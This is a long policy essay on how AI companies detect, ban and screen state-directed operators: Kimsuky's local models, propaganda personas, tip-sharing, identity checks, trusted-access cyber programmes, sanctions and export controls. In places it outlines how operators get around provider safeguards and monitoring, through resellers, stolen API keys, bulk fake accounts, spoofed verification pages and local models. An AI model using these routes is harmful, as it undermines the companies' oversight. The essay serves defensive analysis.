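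Bans do less against operators who can run models on their own computers. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. A clearer case is a defence researcher in China who used Claude to build software for choosing which enemy radars and missile sites to jam or attack first. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected the software to a model running on an internal network, so it may still have a working model after Anthropic's ban.

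In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* covered an investigation of Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group. Genians, a South Korean security company, spent months analysing servers the group used in its attacks and found Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs for running AI models on one's own machine. The group had set up a system to search its documents with these models, so no outside AI company would have seen the documents or the questions.

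TechRadar reports that Kimsuky was still using Cursor, a commercial AI coding tool, though, and collecting software for connecting to commercial services. It may have wanted privacy for its documents and a stronger model for programming. Genians discovered Kimsuky's AI use because it could see the attackers' servers. Security companies may have to do more of this work if operators keep their sensitive prompts away from AI companies.

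Propaganda work is particularly easy to move to another model. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models on consumer hardware could maintain a political persona. He gave four models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, the same eight personas, ranging from far left to far right. Each persona replied to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Each model wrote 1,440 replies to the original posts and another 1,440 to comments that had persuaded the posters.

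The experiment produced 11,520 replies. Another program, also running a small local model, scored how well each one matched the persona's style, tone and political stance. The choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model. When the models had to argue against someone, they kept to their assigned ideology more firmly and produced more extreme content. Olejnik concludes that one person could automate the whole process, including quality control, without using a company's AI service.

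The study didn't test whether the replies persuaded anyone, and no person rated them. The model that scored the replies was also one of the four that wrote them, so it may have scored its own replies too highly. Olejnik does cite an earlier experiment in which a small Llama model, after extra training, was at least as persuasive as GPT-4o in several settings.

Olejnik argues that defenders should focus less on restricting access to models and more on detecting campaigns, because unnaturally consistent personas may reveal them. That makes sense for social media posts but is less convincing for hacking or weapons design, where a stronger model can make more difference. He also wrote that no state had been confirmed running a significant operation on a hosted model, and reasoned that covert operators wouldn't trust an outside company. The officials who have since lost ChatGPT and Claude accounts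 evidently did trust one. They could have used local models, so hosted ones must offer something they value, probably better output or less trouble.

### Tips between companies and researchers

AI companies find some operators only because outsiders notice them. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic. Investigators then found things the radio audience couldn't see, including employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user also had Claude score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

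Anthropic removed the account and built detection for similar ones. But the radio station is older than Claude, and Anthropic doesn't report that the broadcasts stopped. The ban mainly took away a fast way to write and help with office work. The tip may have done more by exposing how the station worked, since listeners and other journalists can use that information.

A tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator who mass-produced political tweets. The tweets praised the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise and attacked opposition politicians. They suited the governing coalition, but Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved. The tweets didn't spread beyond the operator's own network of accounts and paid influencers.

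The tip still helped uncover a covert campaign in an account that might otherwise have looked like an ordinary marketer's. But a tip that someone is running fake accounts is not evidence that a state is paying them.

AI companies sometimes learn from each other's publications that they have dealt with the same operator. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation called "A2Z" in 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic described an operation that had used Claude, and OpenAI recognised from the details that the actor behind A2Z was responsible. The actor had either moved to Claude after OpenAI's ban or had been using both services. If OpenAI had privately shared the account details in 2024, Anthropic might have found the actor earlier.

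Two companies can also see different parts of one operation. Meta, which gave OpenAI the lead on the African news articles, could see that people in Russia and Ukraine administered some of the operation's Facebook pages. It could also see that one page, "Kenya Watchtower", had once been called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators bought it second-hand. OpenAI could see Russian instructions that the user attributed to a manager. Meta removed the pages and OpenAI banned the account, so the operators lost both the account they used for writing and some of their outlets.

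Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly bans a customer and three others act on its list, the customer loses four services and may find it hard to learn why. A company can reduce this risk by investigating the tips it receives and making its own decision. Companies can also share technical details, such as a server address, without sending customers' conversations.

Publishing the details helps people who don't receive them privately, but the operators can read them too. Anthropic withheld the names of countries, institutions and specific techniques from its biology cases because it doesn't claim the scientists intended harm and thought identifying them could put them in danger. It still shared its findings on the virology platform with authorities.

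### Telling governments and warning targets

Governments can do things that AI companies can't, such as arresting a facilitator or changing their own publications. One user linked to Iran had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces, including a list of personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs. Anthropic banned the account and told government authorities. The user may still have the handbooks, but the US Navy can change what its captions reveal. OpenAI also told authorities about the Russian and Iranian operations it disrupted in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny.

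Sharing information with a government isn't always safe. Telling Mali's government about the phone-interception system would have meant telling the customer. Even a trustworthy government might use a tip to open a file on someone who has done nothing wrong, and that person may never hear about it. A company can reduce this risk by sending only the information needed to address the threat.

Stolen passwords still work after a ban, so warning the victims directly can stop further harm. Anthropic says it contacted victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates to help repair the damage. The Russian espionage group copied email from at least eight organisations, however, so a warning sent to one of those mailboxes might reach the hackers first. A phone call to the organisation's security team would be safer.

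Individual targets are harder to help. The Chinese operator who tried to recruit Uyghurs in Syria chose people under financial stress or with relatives in Xinjiang. A warning could help them recognise the approach, but they might not believe a message from an American company, and a clumsy one could expose them to others. A community organisation they trust could probably reach them more safely. Any message over a monitored network might make things worse for the ten people in China whom Claude named for police "control".

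### What employers can be told

An AI company that finds a suspected North Korean worker may be able to identify the employer from code or emails in the account. The most useful warning would give the name the worker uses and say that the same person seems to be working under several identities. It could suggest checking where the company's laptop is, whether someone controls it remotely, and whether the person on video calls matches the identity documents. The employer can check all of this without reading the worker's conversations with the AI.

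The employer should limit the worker's access to data before confronting them, because some of these workers have stolen data and demanded money for it. The employer may also need to stop paying the worker, since the wages could breach sanctions. The person whose identity the worker borrowed is a victim too, and may face tax questions about money they never earned.

A wrong warning could cost an innocent person their job and expose the AI company to a defamation claim. The company would therefore be wise to tell the employer what it observed and how confident it is, and leave the employer to check the worker's identity. A warning that a worker may be using a false identity is also easier to check than a warning that they work for North Korea.

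Privacy law limits what the company can send. The US Stored Communications Act generally stops services that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing their contents. Exceptions include the user's consent, protection of the provider's own rights or property, and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, in which the provider may tell the government. A provider may give records such as names and login addresses to a private company, but generally needs legal process, consent or another exception before giving them to a government. It may be disputed whether the Act covers a given conversation with a chatbot.

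In the European Union, the AI company needs a lawful basis for sharing personal data, and the rules for data about suspected crimes are stricter. Sharing would be simpler if the worker had used the employer's business account, because the employer would then be the AI company's customer and might already be entitled to see how its staff used the service. Otherwise, an AI company that is unsure can go to the police, who can contact the employer and have legal powers to request more information. That takes longer, and the worker may have access to the employer's systems in the meantime.

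### Measuring whether any of this works

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success. Banning 5,000 accounts that belong to one operator may achieve less than banning a single account at the right time. Four other measures would be more informative, but no AI company regularly publishes any of them.

| Measure | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Time to return | How long a ban interrupts an operator | A few cases, such as "within days" for the virology platform |
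| Cost per new account | Whether bans make access more expensive | No figures from AI companies for banned operators |
| Help lost | How much worse the operator's work becomes | Descriptions, such as Anthropic's estimate of the bird flu researcher's limited help |
| Victims warned | How many people could protect themselves | General statements that companies told victims, without totals |

How much a ban disrupts an operator depends on both how long they worked before it and how long they take to return. To use invented figures, an operator who works for 60 days before each ban and returns after three loses about 5% of their time (3 ÷ 63). If the company halves its detection time to 30 days, the loss rises to about 9%. If detection still takes 60 days but returning takes a month, the loss is a third. When returns are as quick as the virology platform's, making it harder to come back could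 achieve more than finding operators slightly sooner.

A company could measure the cost of a new account by tracking what resellers charge. In 2026, Google reported that underground prices had risen. Bans might have made accounts scarcer, but an increase in buyers would also push prices up. If prices rose just after a large round of bans and then fell, that would be better evidence that the bans had an effect.

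The help an operator loses to a ban is probably the hardest effect to measure, because the company would have to know what the operator did afterwards. It could instead ask experts to compare the work the operator got from the company's model with what a free local model produces from the same prompts. If the experts can't tell the two apart, a ban removes little except convenience. The result would probably differ between a police report and malware that evades security software.

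Companies could also estimate what share of returning operators they catch. If partners report 20 operators who have returned to a company's service, and the company had already found five of them, it probably catches about a quarter, provided that the partners used different signals to find them. Companies that exchange tips already have some of the data for this calculation.

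## What identity checks and regional blocks achieve

AI companies also try to keep out unwanted customers before any misuse occurs, by refusing to serve some countries and asking some customers to prove who they are. Banks call these identity checks "know your customer" (KYC), and the law requires banks to run them on nearly everyone. An AI company usually lets people sign up with an email address and perhaps a phone number or a card. It asks for more only if the account looks unusual or the customer wants a riskier tool.

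### Regional blocks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of places where their models are available, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are missing from all three. A block usually relies on the country of the customer's IP address or phone number. In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported countries, even if the companies have their offices somewhere else, such as Singapore. This rule works only when Anthropic knows who the owners are, and a shell company can hide them.

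The published cases can't show how many operators the blocks stop, because threat reports cover only people who got in. Nearly every Chinese, Russian or Iranian operator in those cases got past a block. A police officer who hit one and switched to Qwen would leave no trace at Anthropic, and nobody has counted such people.

Regional blocks also make detection harder because they help push ordinary Chinese developers who want Claude to the same resellers that officials use, and a state-directed customer can hide among those developers.

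### Phone numbers

The best measurements of what a cheap check achieves come from outside AI. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, spent ten months studying the black market in Google accounts that had passed a phone check. They bought 4,695 of these accounts and examined 300,000 more that Google had disabled. As criminals used free internet phone numbers to pass the check, the price of an account fell by 30–40%, until Google began to penalise numbers from the phone companies that criminals abused most. A phone check therefore makes accounts more expensive to buy, but how much more depends on how strictly the company maintains the check.

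Researchers at the University of Cambridge reported in December 2025 that passing a text-message check with a rented number cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia across many online platforms. Even the Japanese price would be trivial for a North Korean worker earning $80,000 a year, though it might matter to someone who needs thousands of accounts.

### Passports and selfies

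A document check is harder to pass. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells customers to have a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card ready, and says they may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and keeps the images, and Anthropic's staff can open them when needed, for instance to review an appeal.

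Most customers probably never see this check. Anthropic says it may appear when someone uses certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for safety and legal reasons. Its revised privacy policy covers the checks from 8 July 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the change concerned a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and who could use the check to appeal. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Anthropic hasn't said what percentage of users will face it.

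OpenAI similarly may ask for identity papers, business records or both before a customer can use certain models and features, according to its *API Organization Verification*, which doesn't name the models. One person can now verify only one account or organisation. When the check began in 2025, one document could verify a new organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. Customers who fail keep the access they already had.

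In the ordinary ChatGPT app, OpenAI has used identity checks mainly to establish age. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (roughly, "What! ChatGPT wants real-name face checks too?") reports that since January 2026 a model has estimated whether a user is a minor. Adults it wrongly restricts can prove their age with a document or a selfie. A North Korean IT worker restricted this way could skip the check, because the restrictions don't prevent ordinary coding or email.

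### Trusted access for risky work

A company's security team and a spy may send identical requests to test a break-in method. AI companies therefore make their models refuse many such requests but allow some of them for customers they have vetted. By late 2026, the three largest American developers all had such a programme for cybersecurity.

| Programme | Who can join | What they must show | What it opens |
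|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals: an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | A separate approval and stronger verification | Fewer refusals on general models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval |
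| Anthropic's Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Identity, a description of the work, and promised security controls | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks |
| Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized Access | Organisations only | More security controls; for Specialized Access, an in-depth review involving the US government | The same models, at a higher level of access |
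| Google's Fairwind | Organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies | A background check on security history and ethical record | A Gemini model specialised for cybersecurity |

The details come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Everyone else can still use GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's general models, but with the standard safeguards. The companies give access to only a few partners at first. Shortly before Astra's launch, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced hacking abilities. Google also limited an earlier cybersecurity model to a handful of partners and, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026), published no criteria for choosing them.

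Liu explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the two models are identical except that Mythos has looser safeguards, and that vetted people can get access to Mythos through a cybersecurity or life sciences programme.

In its cybersecurity programme, Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These factors bear directly on state direction, and a passport check doesn't cover them. However, a contractor that hides its government clients from the public could hide them from Anthropic too.

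### How the checks fare against the record

A document check shows that a person exists, and a live selfie shows that the person was in front of a camera, but neither shows who will use the account the next day. The North Korean hiring scheme depends on that gap, and employers who were paying salaries checked applicants much more closely than an AI company checks its customers.

In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to spot scams, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. It had held four video interviews and run a background check, which found no problems because the identity belonged to a real American. The applicant had used AI to alter a stock photograph. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when the new employee's laptop started loading malware.

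A willing helper is even harder to catch. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, an American living in Maryland, used his own name to get jobs at 13 companies and let someone in Shenyang, China, do the work. US authorities believed this person was North Korean. For one job, Vong held up his passport and driving licence on a video call with the chief executive. Both were real, so he would have passed any identity check. A court sentenced him to 15 months in prison in December 2025.

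People can also defeat identity checks without a helper, as a criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 did. The Russian-speaking group, which has no reported link to a government, opened accounts in bulk on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, automated some of the identity steps, and kept the verified accounts for later. In a separate scheme, it lured victims to imitation verification pages that relayed everything to the real service. The victims completed a genuine check on themselves, and the group captured their documents and logged-in sessions.

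Anthropic doesn't report that the group used either method against an AI company. But many exchanges are legally required to verify their customers and have years of practice at it, so AI companies have little reason to expect their own newer checks to do better. In the second scheme, the document was genuine and the face was live, so stricter checks of either would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use a hardware key. Because the key responds only to the real site, it helps protect honest customers from theft through imitation login pages, but it does nothing about a customer like Vong, who has agreed to the deception.

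### What the checks do achieve

The clearest benefit of identity checks is that they make it expensive to open accounts in bulk. Moonshot AI used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay requests to Claude. If each had needed a different person's papers, at the $20 to $200 per item that one North Korean cell paid brokers, the documents alone would have cost between about $108,000 and $1.1 million. The cost would probably be higher, since brokers often sell only images, while the AI companies ask to see the physical document and sometimes the person's face.

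Document checks would hurt account farms and propagandists who use dozens of accounts much more than they would hurt a North Korean worker with one job and one subscription. For a worker earning $80,000, a $200 document is 0.25% of a year's salary. But the worker would need another identity after a ban, so the checks make each ban more effective.

Identity checks also give investigators a name, a document and a face, any of which may turn up again elsewhere. If the account holder is a paid helper, police can question them, and they may know who is paying. If the identity is stolen, the details lead to a victim. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who customers are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. It doesn't say whether that allows comparing one customer's selfie with everyone else's, which would be the obvious way to find a face that appears on several accounts.

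The evidence for restricting the strongest models is encouraging but thin. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos and only one case of misuse, an attempt to harvest their abilities. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, but never reached the model. However, Fable and Mythos were available for only part of the period the report covers, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it noticed.

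No AI company has published a before-and-after measurement of its checks. Finance has had know-your-customer (KYC) rules for decades, and research on them is discouraging. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require such firms to identify their customers. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. Much of the weakness came from firms not carrying out the check, which better document scanning wouldn't fix.

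Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal money. His estimate is based on the money that authorities recover, so it leaves out criminals the rules deter. Regional blocks are hard to judge for the same reason, since the operators they deter are not counted.

### Who gets around a check without facing it

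An identity check applies to the person who opens an account, but many people use a model through someone else's account. OpenAI and Google forbid members of their trusted-access programmes to resell or share access, which constrains honest security companies. Outside those programmes, a reseller with one verified person can give access to hundreds of customers whom the AI company never checks.

Software companies that legitimately build products on a model create the same problem. The AI company may have checked the software company, but it has usually not checked the people who use the product. The vetted programmes have strict rules about this. OpenAI bars the use of Daybreak in anything customer-facing. Anthropic lets approved firms do security work for clients, provided that the clients receive only finished results and never write prompts. It isn't yet accepting applications for products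 that customers operate. Ordinary access has no such limits, since most businesses that buy access to a model want to offer it to their own customers.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their cloud platforms, where the platform holds the customer's billing records. To join Anthropic's cybersecurity programme through a cloud platform, a customer must link the cloud account to an Anthropic one, which gives Anthropic an identity to review. Amazon's Bedrock service can't yet support the human review of automated warnings that the programme normally requires, so Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that already have an exemption from data retention. These customers can use the programme with zero data retention, so Anthropic has to rely on vetting them instead of the monitoring it uses elsewhere.

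Stolen keys defeat identity checks because the thief is using the victim's verified account. The newest rules should help. Anthropic will stop members of Defense Access from using API keys after 15 December 2026, and until then their keys expire after seven days. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. A seven-day expiry would have cut that by at least two-thirds, unless they also stole the replacement. OpenAI goes further with GPT-6 Cyber, accepting requests only from network addresses the customer has registered.

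Anyone can download and use open-weight models without an identity check, so very burdensome checks on hosted models would presumably push more operators towards open-weight ones.

### Sanctions and unwitting service

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose civil penalties on an American company that unknowingly breaks sanctions on North Korea by serving a sanctioned party, but criminal charges require a wilful violation. The maximum civil penalty is more than $370,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. The ban covers services as well as payments, so providing a free account could count as a violation. OFAC's guidelines set much lower penalties for companies that had no reason to know of the violation and that report themselves.

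Two settlements with other technology companies suggest what OFAC would ask. In 2021 BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments for merchants, paid OFAC $507,375. It had screened the merchants but not their buyers, even though it had location data showing that some buyers were in North Korea, Iran and other sanctioned places. In 2023 Microsoft paid OFAC about $3 million over software that reached customers in Cuba, Iran, Syria and Russia. This happened partly because Microsoft sold through resellers and lacked full information about the final buyers.

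An AI company that sells through intermediaries resembles both. Its position would be weak if its own login records pointed to North Korea and nobody had checked them. It would be much stronger if the worker had used an American's identity and connected from a house in Arizona, because a reasonable check would have found nothing.

### The stalled rule on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out computing power. Cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities, keep records, and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting on AI training came from one that President Biden signed in October 2023.

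Commerce had issued no final rule when Biden left office, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back. The 2021 order survived, but the proposal seems to have stalled. The proposal would have had little direct effect on chatbots anyway, because it covered services on which customers run software they choose. It might have helped investigators indirectly, because companies renting out the servers that operators use to hide their location would have had to verify their customers.

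### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic said it couldn't shut out only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. An AI company can normally guess where its customers are but has no record of their nationality.

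According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order relied on a power over emerging technologies and on the risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce often sends private letters like this one about chip sales, but normally about particular buyers. An order covering every foreigner had no precedent.

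It is also unclear whether the law allows it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that Commerce may not have had that power already. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

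Commerce exempted some trusted partners and their foreign staff from the Mythos restriction on 26 June, then ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The government has since moved to an unpublished framework for new models, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls voluntary in name only. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

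Nationality would be a poor test for state-directed operators. Vong is American, as is Christina Chapman, who ran the Arizona laptop farm. A North Korean worker using a stolen American identity would also appear American on paper. A nationality rule would mostly have stopped people like the Canadian employees.

### The case against checking everyone

Widespread identity checks would greatly reduce ordinary customers' privacy. A document check links a verified name to everything a customer tells a chatbot. Pham and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company "could be required to produce" users' most sensitive chats in a lawsuit. An AI company that insisted on identifying everyone would also have to refuse prompts relayed by anonymising services.

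Dissidents have the most to lose from identity checks. An Iranian or Chinese critic of the government may be safer if no record links their passport to their questions. Even a phone check can expose them, because the code is sent by text message over a network that the state may monitor. Regional blocks already shut out many of these people.

Other people have no documents to show. The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people, most of them in Africa and South Asia, lack official proof of identity. OpenAI accepts identity papers only from countries on its supported list. It accepts residence permits, so a recognised refugee in Germany could probably pass, but someone who fled without papers and is still waiting for an asylum decision could not.

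Checks also go wrong, and the customer may have no remedy. OpenAI withdrew Daybreak Blue from some individuals after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI also says that the programme allows no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and that support staff can't override a result. Combined with the limit of one account per person, these rules could harm victims of identity theft. If a North Korean worker verified an account with an American's stolen papers, the American might later find that their identity was already linked to an account.

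The data collected in identity checks can also be stolen. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, raised concerns about the facial data in Anthropic's checks, which customers can't change after a leak as they could a password. ID Tech Wire reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about vendors concentrating sensitive identity data. Geudens, in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that compulsory checks contribute to the crime they are meant to prevent, but his main example, a theft of data on about 1.2 million people in Belgium from a contractor that served recycling centres, has little to do with identity checks. A more relevant example is the chat service Discord, which disclosed in October 2025 that hackers had reached a support contractor's systems and might have seen the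 identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal against a decision about their age.

Checking everyone could also drive away many honest customers. Suppose 1% of honest customers at the invented company, which has 10 million accounts and 1,000 state-directed operators, can't or won't show a document. Even if the check stopped every operator, the company would lose about 100,000 honest customers, or 100 for each operator. Checking only the customers who want help with hacking or dangerous biology would affect far fewer people.

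A company could limit the harm from a breach by deleting the face and document images as soon as the check is complete and keeping only the result. Investigators would then lose the most useful parts of the trail.
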